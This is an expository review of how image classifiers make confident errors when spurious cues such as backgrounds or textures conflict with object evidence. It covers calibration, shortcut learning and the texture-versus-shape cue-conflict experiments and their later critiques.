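# Confident errors of image classifiers when a misleading cue conflicts with the object

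## Confidence, object evidence and misleading cues

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes and gives a score for its answer. Almost all classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled photographs. Anything that tends to accompany a label in those photographs can help a network answer correctly, even if it is unrelated to the label's meaning. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a network can recognise many cows partly by the grass. When a cow is somewhere else, the animal and its surroundings suggest different classes. Researchers collect or construct such images to find out what a classifier relies on. Several of the best-known experiments recorded only the answer, although the score matters just as much to anyone deciding whether to trust that answer.

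In an often-repeated example, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) lists the five highest-scoring tags that Clarifai, a commercial image-tagging service, gave to each photograph of a cow. For a cow on a pasture, the tags were Cow, Pasture and Grass at 0.99 each, then No Person and Mammal at 0.98. For a cow on a beach, they were No Person at 0.99, Water at 0.98, and Beach, Outdoors and Seashore at 0.97, with Cow missing from the list. A third photograph, also by the water, was tagged Mammal at 0.96 but again not Cow.

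The example is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The scores for one photograph add up to nearly five, so the service evidently scored each tag separately instead of dividing a total probability of one among competing classes. Water and Beach are also correct descriptions of a beach. The service's mistake was leaving out Cow, and the published list shows only that Cow scored no higher than 0.97. The photographs also don't show the same cow against different backgrounds. For a more systematic test, Beery and colleagues trained a network on pictures from fixed wildlife cameras. It misclassified 19.06% of animal pictures from camera sites it had trained on and 41.04% from new sites. These error rates don't measure how confident the network was.

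### From logits to confidence

Most experiments with misleading cues use classifiers whose classes compete. The last layer of such a network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

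p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

Here z(k) is the logit of class k, and K is the number of classes. Logits of 5, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%, so the network predicts the first class. Its confidence is the probability of the predicted class, 94.6%. The margin is the highest logit minus the second highest, 5 − 2 = 3.

With two classes, the margin determines the confidence exactly, so a margin of 3 always means 95.3%. With more classes, the confidence also depends on the scores of the remaining classes. If a network has a thousand classes and the other 999 all score 3 below the top class, the top class gets a confidence of 2.0%.

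Researchers usually judge such probabilities by their calibration. Among 100 predictions that a calibrated classifier makes at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. The expected calibration error measures how far a classifier departs from this standard. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of predictions in its bin. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a single number chosen on held-out images. This changes the probabilities but keeps the order of the classes, so every predicted label stays the same.

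A classifier is calibrated with respect to a particular mix of images. According to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Guo and colleagues assumed that training, validation and test images all come from one distribution, and for a long time most of the field tested new methods under that condition. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021), Wald, Feder and colleagues give a medical example of the errors this assumption can hide. A classifier gives some patients a 0.9 probability of illness, but 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. If each hospital contributes the same number of these patients, the score is correct for the combined group but too high for the first hospital and too low for the second.

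Wald and colleagues treat that kind of disagreement as a warning that the classifier relies on something whose link with illness varies from place to place, such as the marks technicians put on X-rays. They also proved that a linear classifier on normally distributed features must give the unreliable features no weight if it is calibrated in enough sufficiently varied settings at once (more than twice as many as there are unreliable features). Calibration in a single setting does not guarantee this.

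The networks of 2017 tended to be overconfident even on familiar images, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. On badly corrupted copies of the images, however, it left EVA's error 0.018 to 0.034 higher than without scaling. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of geospatial images, found that temperature scaling made almost no difference under heavy cloud, with an error of 0.400 before and 0.403 after. These results show that good calibration on ordinary test images is a poor guide to confidence on unusual ones. They apply only partly to misleading cues, because corruption and cloud mostly degrade an image, whereas a misleading cue points to a specific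 wrong class.

### Spurious cues and shortcuts

Object evidence is anything in the image that belongs to the object that defines the correct label, such as the cow's outline or head. A spurious cue is an image property, such as the pasture, that appeared with the label in training but does not define it. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue and works until the cue and the object indicate different labels.

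Ordinary testing does not expose shortcuts, because researchers usually split one collection at random into training and test images, so any coincidental pattern in the training images also appears in the test images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with a three-layer network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned position. Tests on images like the training images could not have shown whether the network used shape, position or the number of white pixels, which also differed because the moons were smaller.

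Real image collections usually contain some exceptions to the coincidence between label and cue, and a shortcut causes errors on those exceptions. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, group images by both label and cue, so that waterbirds over water form one group and waterbirds over land another. Training images with a rare combination of label and cue form a minority group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that standard training gave consistently poor accuracy on such groups. The networks often still classified every minority image in the training set correctly because they had overfitted to those images, so training accuracy did not reveal the problem.

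### A model with two cues

A small calculation shows how an error can come with high confidence. Suppose a classifier must choose between classes A and B, which are equally common. The image shows an object of class A together with a spurious cue for class B. Let the object add a to the log-odds for A, and let the cue add b to the log-odds for B, where log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Then

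P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b − a)))

With a = 1 and b = 4, the classifier wrongly predicts B with 95.3% confidence. If the cue also favoured A, the contributions would add up to 5, and the classifier would correctly predict A with 99.3% confidence. The conflict therefore makes the prediction wrong but lowers confidence by only four percentage points. The difference is much clearer in the signed margin, which counts a confidence score as negative when the answer is wrong. Jones and colleagues use half the log-odds as their score, which gives a margin of −1.5 for the conflicting image and +2.5 for the agreeing one.

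When a = b = 4, the classifier gives a probability of 50%. It would give the same probability if the image held no evidence, so we can't tell from a probability near 50% whether the image contains strong conflicting evidence or none.

Adding the log-odds from the object and the cue is correct when the two are independent within each class. Among waterbirds, for example, this means that how clearly the bird shows does not help predict whether there is water behind it. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) derives the rule from Bayes' theorem. The rule also subtracts the log-odds of the classes' base rates, which are zero when the classes are equally common. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses a model of the same form in which each feature is a number, centred on +μ for one value and −μ for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A feature reading of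 z then contributes 2μz to the log-odds. Evidence can therefore be strong because the feature stands out in this image (z is far from zero) or because it separates the classes well in general (μ is large), and "cue strength" can mean either.

A classifier can make confident errors even when its inferences from the training data are sound. One of the synthetic tests in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* replaces images with pairs of numbers. The first number stands for the object and matches the label 75% of the time in every dataset. The second stands for the cue and matches the label 95% of the time in one training set, 70% in another, and only 10% in the test set. A network with standard training had 9.9% accuracy on the test set. The experiment recorded accuracy, not confidence, but the probabilities that an ideal learner would give can be calculated from the model that generated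 the data.

If the two training sets are equally large, the cue is right 82.5% of the time in training, which gives it log-odds of 1.55, compared with 1.10 for the object. The best classifier for those data follows the cue whenever the two disagree, with 61.1% confidence, and has 93.4% confidence when they agree. These confidence levels exactly match its accuracy on the training data. On the test data, it is right in 3.6% of the disagreements and 25% of the agreements.

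Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, fitted a linear classifier to points with two features, only one of which determined the label. When the other feature correlated with the label in training, the fitted boundary tilted, and the classifier mislabelled a large region far from it. They measured confidence by distance from the boundary, so these were confident errors. A Bayesian logistic regression, which is meant to account for uncertainty about where the boundary lies, also had regions where it was confident and wrong. Active learning, in which researchers request labels only where the classifier is unsure, therefore passes over the images that would correct these errors.

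### Four patterns an experiment could find

The additive model is one hypothesis about real networks. When cue and object conflict, confidence might instead follow the cue alone or the object alone. It might also fall further than the additive model predicts, because the network responds to the conflict itself. The table shows all four possibilities for an object of class A with a cue for class B. The calculation in the last row subtracts half the log-odds of the weaker evidence, cue or object, from the winning class's lead. This amount is only illustrative.

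| What confidence follows | a = 1, b = 4 | stronger cue: a = 1, b = 5 | stronger object: a = 2, b = 4 | both stronger: a = 2, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue alone | B, 98.2% | B, 99.3% | B, 98.2% | B, 99.3% |
| Object alone | A, 73.1% | A, 73.1% | A, 88.1% | A, 88.1% |
| Difference | B, 95.3% | B, 98.2% | B, 88.1% | B, 95.3% |
| Difference, with a drop for conflict | B, 92.4% | B, 97.1% | B, 73.1% | B, 88.1% |

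An experimenter can tell the first three rows apart by changing the cue while the object stays fixed, and then changing the object while the cue stays fixed. The last two rows give the same direction of change in each test, so telling them apart requires strengthening the cue and the object evidence by the same amount. Confidence then stays the same if it follows the difference between the two, and falls if the network responds to conflict. A low score on a conflicting image does not prove that the network responds to conflict, since the difference alone also gives low scores whenever the two sides are nearly equal.

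An experimenter cannot set a and b directly in a photograph, but can estimate them by showing the network the object without the cue, the cue without the object, and then both. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, did this with Waterbirds, a collection of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds in which mismatched pairs are rare in training. The logits for the bird on plain grey plus those for the empty background came close to the logits for the complete picture, as the difference pattern requires. However, the comparison pooled matched and mismatched test images, which could have hidden a modest extra drop on the mismatched ones.

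The experimenter also needs the logits of both classes, because probabilities can be misleading. Near 100% they bunch together. With a = 1, raising b from 5 to 7 lifts the log-odds from 4 to 6 but the confidence only from 98.2% to 99.8%. With more than two classes, confidence can also rise while the difference between the two logits stays the same. For example, a ten-class network with logits of 4 for the cue's class, 1 for the object's class and 0 for the rest has a confidence of 83.6%. Adding 3 to the first two logits raises the confidence to 94.6% but leaves the difference at 3. The experimenter needs to record correct answers as well as errors. In the additive model an error occurs only where b exceeds a, so among errors alone, strong object evidence appears only with even stronger cue evidence, and the two seem to rise together.

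Accuracy shows only whether the object evidence or the cue was stronger, not by how much. With object evidence a = 1, a cue of 1.1 produces an error at 52.5% confidence and a cue of 4 produces one at 95.3%, although each counts as one mistake. Doubling every logit in a network changes no labels, but it raises confidence in the second error to 99.8%.

Psychologists face the same difficulty when they study how confident people are in what they see. On one account, confidence follows the balance of evidence between the options. On another, people choose by that balance but base their confidence mainly on the evidence for the option they chose. Both accounts predict the same choices. *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces* explains that the total amount of evidence should be irrelevant when the two options are symmetrical. Researchers can therefore distinguish the accounts by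 raising the evidence for both options together.

Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, ran that test on neural networks. They superimposed two images, such as a handwritten 4 and a 6, and the network had to name the one with the higher contrast. Both images had low contrast in one condition and high contrast in the other, at levels chosen to keep accuracy the same. Across 100 trained networks, confidence was higher when both images had high contrast. If conflicting evidence lowered confidence, it would have been lower in that condition, and the difference in evidence between the two images does not predict the increase either. The researchers attribute the effect to training on images of varying contrast, for which an ideal observer would show the same bias.

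The result is limited evidence about misleading cues for two reasons. Both digits were objects, and neither was a spurious cue. The confidence also came from a separate output that the researchers had trained to predict whether the answer was right, whereas most classifiers report a softmax probability. The underlying theory is also disputed. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* points out that models that base confidence only on evidence for the chosen option usually rank poorly when researchers compare them with a wider set of rival models.

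## Images that combine one object's shape with another's texture

Cue-conflict images take their shape from one class and their texture from another. The most famous is a cat with the skin of an elephant. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used such images in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* to test whether image classifiers recognise objects by shape or by texture. Until the late 2010s, most researchers assumed that classifiers used shape, with the first layers of a network detecting edges, later layers assembling them into wheels and windows, and the last layers recognising the car. But networks could still classify pictures whose overall shape had dissolved into texture, and they did badly on sketches. They even reached high accuracy on ImageNet when researchers gave them only patches too small to show a whole object.

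In an ordinary photograph, elephant skin is evidence that the animal is an elephant. It is misleading in these images only because the researchers moved it onto another animal. Treating the shape's class as the correct answer is a convention, although nearly all human answers match that class.

### Making the images

Geirhos and colleagues began with 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle, truck and clock. They added 48 texture pictures, three per category. For animals, these were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. Most man-made objects have no distinctive surface, so the researchers used pictures of many copies of the object side by side, such as rows of bottles.

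They then showed all these pictures to four networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and replaced any picture that one of the four got wrong. A network could then not fail on a mixed image simply because it did not recognise the pictures used to make it. This check guarantees that each network can recognise the textures alone, but not the shapes alone, because the object photographs also contain natural texture. When the researchers filled the objects in with black to leave silhouettes, the networks did much worse than people, and the gap was wider still for edge drawings. The networks might have failed only because such pictures look so unlike photographs, so the researchers turned to conflict images.

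These images were made with style transfer, which uses a neural network's internal features to describe two pictures. It records which features occur where in the object photograph, and which features tend to occur together anywhere in the texture picture. It then repeatedly adjusts the pixels of a new image until the image fits both descriptions. The result has the contours of the cat and the surface of the elephant, although *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the transferred texture also carries colour and pieces of outline.

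The pictures allowed 160 × 48 = 7,680 combinations, too many for one experimental session. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. Eighty of these combine a category with itself, such as a bicycle shape with a bicycle texture. The researchers excluded these 80 because they contain no conflict, and analyzed the other 1,200.

### Collecting the answers

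Ten people judged the full set in a laboratory, taking 47 minutes each. In each trial, they saw a small square to fix their gaze, then the image. The image was shown for 300 milliseconds according to the main text, but 200 according to the appendix, whose total of 2.2 seconds per trial fits the shorter time. A noise pattern followed, meant to limit feedback processing in the brain and so make the comparison with the networks fairer. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were told to guess if unsure and that there was no right or wrong answer. The experiment recorded their choices but not their confidence.

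The networks had 1,000 ImageNet classes to choose from, so the researchers mapped these to the same 16 categories with WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Tabby cat, for example, counts as cat. This step can change the results considerably. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network whose first choice is rabbit can be counted as answering cat if rabbit is not on the shorter list and cat comes next. They averaged the results of many ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, the same general type as the four original networks. With the restricted list, 20% of answers matched the shape and 30% the texture. With all 1,000 classes, the figures were 4% and 21%. Shape therefore accounted for 40% of the answers that matched either cue on the restricted list and 16% on the full one.

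### Shape bias

Geirhos and colleagues summarised the answers in a score called shape bias:

shape bias = N(shape) / [N(shape) + N(texture)]

N(shape) is the number of answers that match the shape's category, and N(texture) is the number that match the texture's category. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks had far lower shape biases, at 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Three other ImageNet networks (one very deep, one very wide and one very compact) had similar results, as did a network trained on a different dataset, Open Images.

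People's preference for shape was also hard to override. Ten more participants, told to ignore the texture, answered almost exactly like those given neutral instructions. Another ten, told to ignore the shape and click on the texture's category, still showed a substantial shape bias.

The shape bias formula leaves out answers that match neither cue. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) repeated the measurement with a ResNet-50 and found a shape bias of 21.4%, but the network's answer matched either cue in only 65.8% of the images. So across the whole set, its answers matched the shape in about 14% of images, the texture in 52%, and neither in 34%. Kim and colleagues note that a network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

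These results are counts of labels, so they do not show how confident the networks were in their texture answers. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) notes that a network's inner layers may still encode shape when it does not determine the output. The paper also cautions that these images show which cue determines the label when shape and texture conflict, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each.

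### The probabilities for the cat with elephant skin

The paper does print some probabilities, in its opening figure. They are ResNet-50's three highest for each of three pictures:

| Picture | Highest | Second | Third | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant skin alone | Indian elephant, 81.4% | indri, 10.3% | black swan, 8.2% | 99.9% |
| Photograph of a cat | tabby cat, 71.1% | grey fox, 17.3% | Siamese cat, 3.3% | 91.7% |
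| Cat with elephant skin | Indian elephant, 63.9% | indri, 26.4% | black swan, 9.6% | 99.9% |

The network was least confident on the conflict image, giving its answer, elephant, a probability of 64%, which is 17.5 percentage points lower than for elephant skin alone. Almost none of the lost probability went to cats: 16.1 points went to the indri, a lemur from Madagascar, and 1.4 to the black swan. The other 997 classes, including every kind of cat, share about 0.1%, or at most 0.25% allowing for rounding. The network had also given the indri and the black swan some probability when shown the elephant skin alone.

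The difference between two classes' logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The elephant's logit exceeded the indri's by 2.07 for the skin alone and by 0.88 for the conflict image, where it was still at least 5.5 above that of any cat class. A small margin or middling confidence therefore does not necessarily mean that the correct class is close behind. In a two-class problem it always would, because the only other class receives all the remaining probability.

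It is unclear why the indri's probability rose so much. Style transfer does not copy elephant skin perfectly, and the cat's contours may have made the animal look more like a lemur. The three pictures also can't show whether the network adds up the evidence from shape and texture. Testing this would require a picture of the cat's shape without a competing texture, and the cat in the photograph has its own fur. A silhouette would come closer, but the figure includes no probabilities for one.

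The researchers chose this image to illustrate their argument, and it may not be typical of the other 1,199. The paper's conclusions are based on the label counts.

### Training without useful textures

A network may rely on texture because of how it is built or because texture helps it classify its training images. To find out which, Geirhos and colleagues made a second version of ImageNet, called Stylized-ImageNet, in which each image has the style of a randomly chosen painting. Brushwork and colours are then unrelated to the class, while the object's overall shape is mostly preserved. They used a faster style-transfer method than for the test images, partly because there were so many images and partly so that the results would not depend on a single method.

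They then trained a ResNet-50 on the new images, starting from a network already trained on ordinary ImageNet. Its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The architecture was the same, so the strong preference for texture must have come largely from the training data. The additive model predicts this, because a cue that is equally common in every class has log-odds of zero, and a classifier gains nothing by using it.

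A companion experiment shows how useful texture is for classifying ordinary ImageNet images. The researchers tested a modified ResNet-50 in which each feature covers a patch of only 9 × 9 pixels, and counted an answer as right if the correct class was among the top five. Its accuracy was 70.0% when they trained and tested it on ImageNet, but 10.0% when they trained and tested it on Stylized-ImageNet. The standard ResNet-50 dropped much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%. Small patches are enough to classify most ordinary photographs, so training on such photographs does little to make a network learn anything harder.

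Training only on stylised images reduced top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.13% to 60.18%. Training on both stylised and ordinary images, then fine-tuning on ImageNet, gave 76.72%. The experiment recorded only accuracy and labels, so it is unknown whether the retrained network became less confident in the texture answers it still gave.

A high shape bias is weaker evidence of shape recognition than the name suggests. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested networks on scenes whose parts together form an object, such as a cat made out of a city. A ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred images named the hidden shape in 14.32% of them, compared with 8.71% for a ResNet-50 with standard training. The internal features of the network trained on style-transferred images still grouped the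 pictures mainly by scene.

### Shape bias in later models

The four original networks date from 2012 to 2015, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. Three later papers give a better idea of the range of scores. Lu and colleagues trained networks on images that imitate the development of human sight. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, compared several large models and then blurred the test images. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, studied vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in words.

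| System | Shape bias | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | Wolff and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 22% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 81% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, standard training on the ecoset collection | 34% | Lu and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, developmental training on ecoset | 90% | Lu and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, trained to match images with captions | 60% | Wolff and colleagues |
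| The same OpenCLIP model, test images blurred | 96% | Wolff and colleagues |
| ViT-22B, a network with 22 billion parameters | 87% | Wolff and colleagues |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 99% | Wolff and colleagues |
| Vision-language models, multiple-choice questions | 52.9–73.8% | Gavrikov and colleagues |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. For example, Lu and colleagues report the median over the 16 categories instead of pooling all the answers. Even so, neural networks clearly do not all have a strong texture bias.

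A network's shape bias score depends heavily on the test images. Blurring them raised OpenCLIP's shape bias from 60% to 96%, while its accuracy on a wider set of altered images fell from 78% to 72%. An ordinary ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80% in the same way. Neither network was retrained. The scores rose because blurring removes fine detail, including much of the texture, so the networks relied more on shape.

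Wolff and colleagues question the popular explanation that Imagen's score comes from its training to generate images. Imagen shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, and OpenCLIP scored 91% when the test images were shrunk in the same way. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), which studies networks trained both to classify and to generate, still describes generative models as leaning much more towards shape. The resizing result doesn't rule out a contribution from generative training, but it makes Imagen's score alone poor evidence for one.

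In the developmental training of Lu and colleagues, a network's training images start out as a newborn would see them and gradually improve to what a 25-year-old would see. Contrast mattered more than blur. In separate tests, gradually improving sharpness alone raised shape bias from 34% to 41%, while gradually improving sensitivity to contrast alone raised it to 73%. A milder version of the full schedule reached a shape bias of 70% without reducing accuracy on ordinary photographs, which rose slightly from 62.99% to 65.03%.

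The wording of the question also affects whether vision-language models favor shape or texture. Gavrikov and colleagues shifted the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 between 49% and 72% by rewriting the prompt, with little effect on the share of answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

Most of the large models in the table are several years old, and there appear to be no published shape-bias scores for the leading commercial models of late 2026. The nearest recent evidence concerns a related conflict. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested current open-weight vision-language models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families on images that combine the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another. When people's answers matched one of the two pictures, they chose the one with the coarse structure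 79.5% of the time. The highest figure for any model was 61.0%, and the Gemma models favoured the fine detail. Current models evidently still give fine detail more weight than people do, although fine detail is not the same as texture.

### Probabilities across whole sets of images

The 2024 paper by Gavrikov and colleagues seems to be the only one to report probabilities over the full set of texture-shape images. The researchers gave three vision-language models, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, InternVL-Chat 1.1 and MoE-LLaVA-Phi2, a list of 16 lettered options and asked for a single letter. They computed each option's probability with a softmax over the logits for the possible first words of the reply. The models put almost all of their probability on one option, so the shape's class and the texture's class each tended to receive either nearly all of it or almost none.

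The researchers conclude that the language part of the model effectively disregards the losing cue. The ranking of the options is better evidence for this than the extreme probabilities, which a moderately large difference between logits can produce even when both cues count. If the losing cue had counted for much, its class should usually have come second. For LLaVA-NeXT, the shape and texture classes took the top two places in only 17.7% of cases, and the runner-up was usually a class that matched neither, as with the cat in elephant skin. The losing cue probably still had some influence, because choosing the runner-up at random from the other 15 options would put both classes in the top two in at most 6.7% of cases.

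The 2026 study by Gavrikov and colleagues measured the balance between cues more directly, though not for texture and shape. It covers seven other conflicts, including the left half of an image against the right, and a pictured object against a word written across it. For each image, the researchers rescaled the probabilities of the conflicting classes to add up to one. They then computed a "cue fairness" score, which is 1 for an even split and 0 if one cue gets all the probability. With two cues, the score is twice the smaller share, so half the average score is the average smaller share.

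When the written word contradicted the object, average fairness was 0.33 for InternVL3.5-8B and 0.04 for Gemma-4-12B, meaning that the stronger cue in an image received on average 83.5% and 98%, respectively, of the probability split between the two cues. InternVL leaned clearly toward one cue in a typical image, but the direction changed from image to image, so its labels were nearly balanced overall. Among answers that matched either cue, it chose the object in 56.7% and the word in 43.3%. Fairness also varied widely, so how one-sided an answer is depends strongly on the image. The study did not strengthen one cue while holding the other fixed, and its rescaled shares ignore probability given to the remaining options.

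No comparable figures seem to exist for the ImageNet classifiers that made the texture-shape images famous, and no one appears to have measured any model's calibration on the set. Measuring calibration requires deciding which answer is right. If the shape counts as right, the ResNet-50 in the 2022 re-measurement was correct on about 14% of the images, so it would be calibrated only if its average confidence were also about 14%. The one conflict image with published probabilities has a confidence of 63.9%.

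## Whether the texture-shape images isolate texture

When a network calls the cat with elephant skin an elephant, it has followed texture only if the skin added only texture to the image. The answer shows a preference for texture only if the network could also have recognised the cat. Later researchers have questioned whether these conditions hold and how the original study counted answers. The counting matters most for confidence, because it left out most of the classes to which a network could assign probability.

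### What comes along with the texture

Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same everywhere. A picture packed with bottles counts as a texture under this definition, though a single bottle does not. Each bottle in the picture still has an outline, so a network might label the picture "bottle" because it recognised one small bottle. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* gives the example of a boat covered in the texture of chairs, in which colours and parts of the chairs' outlines remain visible.

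Kim and colleagues looked for such leakage by comparing how well networks recognised each class in different kinds of picture. If the conflict images fully preserved shape, the classes that networks easily recognised by shape in them should also have been easy to recognise as silhouettes and edge drawings. The results matched for edge drawings but mostly not for silhouettes. Recognition of the textures also correlated with recognition of pure shapes, though the two should have been unrelated. This is weak evidence of leakage, since a class that networks generally recognise well tends to score well in every version. The outlines visible in the images are stronger evidence.

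Leakage weakens the original claim less than it appears to, because Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local texture with the global shape of an object, and a fragment of a chair is still a local detail. The networks may have relied on small outlines and colours as well as surface patterns, but that would not mean they used the overall shape of the boat.

### Texture in the background

Style transfer applies texture to the whole picture, including the empty space around the object. Convolutional networks combine evidence from all positions, so a texture that fills the background adds evidence for its class. In some images the texture also hides the object. Kim and colleagues show a keyboard that is unrecognisable under elephant texture and a bear that disappears under clock texture.

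Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested how much the background matters. They faded the texture around each object in the original conflict images to white in six steps, leaving the texture inside the outline. They gave each network a reference image, a picture with the same shape but a different texture, and one with the same texture but a different shape. They compared the network's internal features just before its output layer rather than asking it for labels. If the reference was closer to the picture with the same shape, they counted a shape choice.

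A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose shape only 2% of the time with the full background and slightly more than half the time with a white background. Several other networks reached 70–80%, and one trained without labels came close to 100%. Ordinary classification gave a very similar pattern for the networks that could be tested that way.

An untrained ResNet-50 with random weights also made mostly shape choices, which is a reason for caution. The matching shapes were in the same position and at the same size, so overlapping pixels could have made the images similar. Tartaglini and colleagues then put the objects at random positions, and the trained networks still chose shape more often than texture. With unfamiliar shapes and textures, however, the tendency to choose shape was weaker, and some networks chose texture more often when the objects were large.

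Fading the background weakens the misleading cue, but it also leaves the object on plain white, where its outline is much easier to see. The experiment therefore reduces the texture evidence and increases the shape evidence at the same time, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

In a related control, Geirhos and colleagues had filled silhouettes with pieces of the texture pictures on a white background. The networks' texture bias was weaker but did not disappear. Tartaglini and colleagues point out that this method removes the object's inner details, such as a cat's eyes, and can add recognisable parts of another object. Their own images kept the inner contours that style transfer had preserved.

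### What people can recognise

In the original comparison with people, participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the 16 categories, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape. Telling participants to choose the texture did not remove their shape bias, but they still used the same icons.

Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in conflict images. The participants named the right shape 78% of the time but the right texture only 42%. They also agreed with one another far less about textures than about shapes. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

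People had recognised nearly all the texture pictures before Geirhos and colleagues combined them with objects. Style transfer evidently made many of the textures hard for people to identify, so people's 95.9% shape bias probably reflects more than a preference for shape. Someone who cannot tell that a surface came from a clock cannot choose the clock, even if they would normally go by texture. This weakens the contrast between people and networks, but it does not explain why the networks chose textures.

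### Why a higher shape bias can mislead

Shape bias is a ratio, so it rises if a network gets better at recognising shapes or worse at recognising textures. Kim and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 trained adversarially, on images with small changes chosen to mislead it, had a shape bias of 74%, compared with 22% after standard training. But in a separate test, it scored lower than the standard network on both pure shapes and pure textures.

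*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) measured shape recognition without using a ratio. Each pair of generated pictures used the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. Only the arrangement of the pieces distinguishes the two objects. A network gets credit only if it recognises both, which would happen by chance in about 1% of pairs.

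Across 86 models, this score correlated with shape bias at 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on stylised images raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the score. A network can therefore stop classifying by texture without becoming much better at recognising whole objects.

### What the missing labels do to confidence

A network trained on ImageNet divides its probability among 1,000 classes, but the original test allowed only 16 categories. According to Tartaglini and colleagues, the test averaged the probabilities of the classes within each category, such as Indian elephant and African elephant for "elephant", and ignored classes outside the 16. The category with the highest average was taken as the network's answer.

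With all the labels allowed, the first choice of the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested matched the shape on 4% of the images and the texture on 21%. On the other 75%, it matched neither, so a high probability for that choice would show confidence in some third class rather than in the texture.

Leaving out classes can greatly change a network's apparent confidence. Suppose a network gives rabbit 70%, cat 12%, dog 10% and bear 8%. Rabbit is not one of the 16 categories. If we remove it and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%, the answer becomes cat, at 40%. The confidence of the network's answer has fallen from 70% to 40%, but the probability of cat has more than tripled. In general, when the scores are sums over each category,

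q(k) = p(k) / S

where p(k) is the original probability of category k, q(k) is its rescaled probability, and S is the total probability of all 16 categories. S cannot exceed 1, so rescaling never lowers the probability of a listed category. It overstates the network's certainty most when the network found the whole list unconvincing.

For the image of a cat with elephant skin, the network gave 26.4% of the probability to indri, which belongs to none of the 16 categories. Removing indri and counting black swan as a bird raises the elephant's share from 63.9% to about 87%, although the network's output has not changed.

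Averaging probabilities within categories can also change which category is predicted, because some categories contain many more ImageNet classes than others. If 50 dog breeds share 50% of the probability and two elephant classes share 4%, the averages are 1% for dog and 2% for elephant, so the prediction is elephant.

These calculations affect any confidence that researchers compute from the 16 categories alone, but not the published probabilities for the cat with elephant skin, which came from the full list. The vision-language models that had to choose one of 16 lettered options were similarly restricted. Their nearly certain answers show how they divided probability among those options, and they might have named something else if they could have answered freely.

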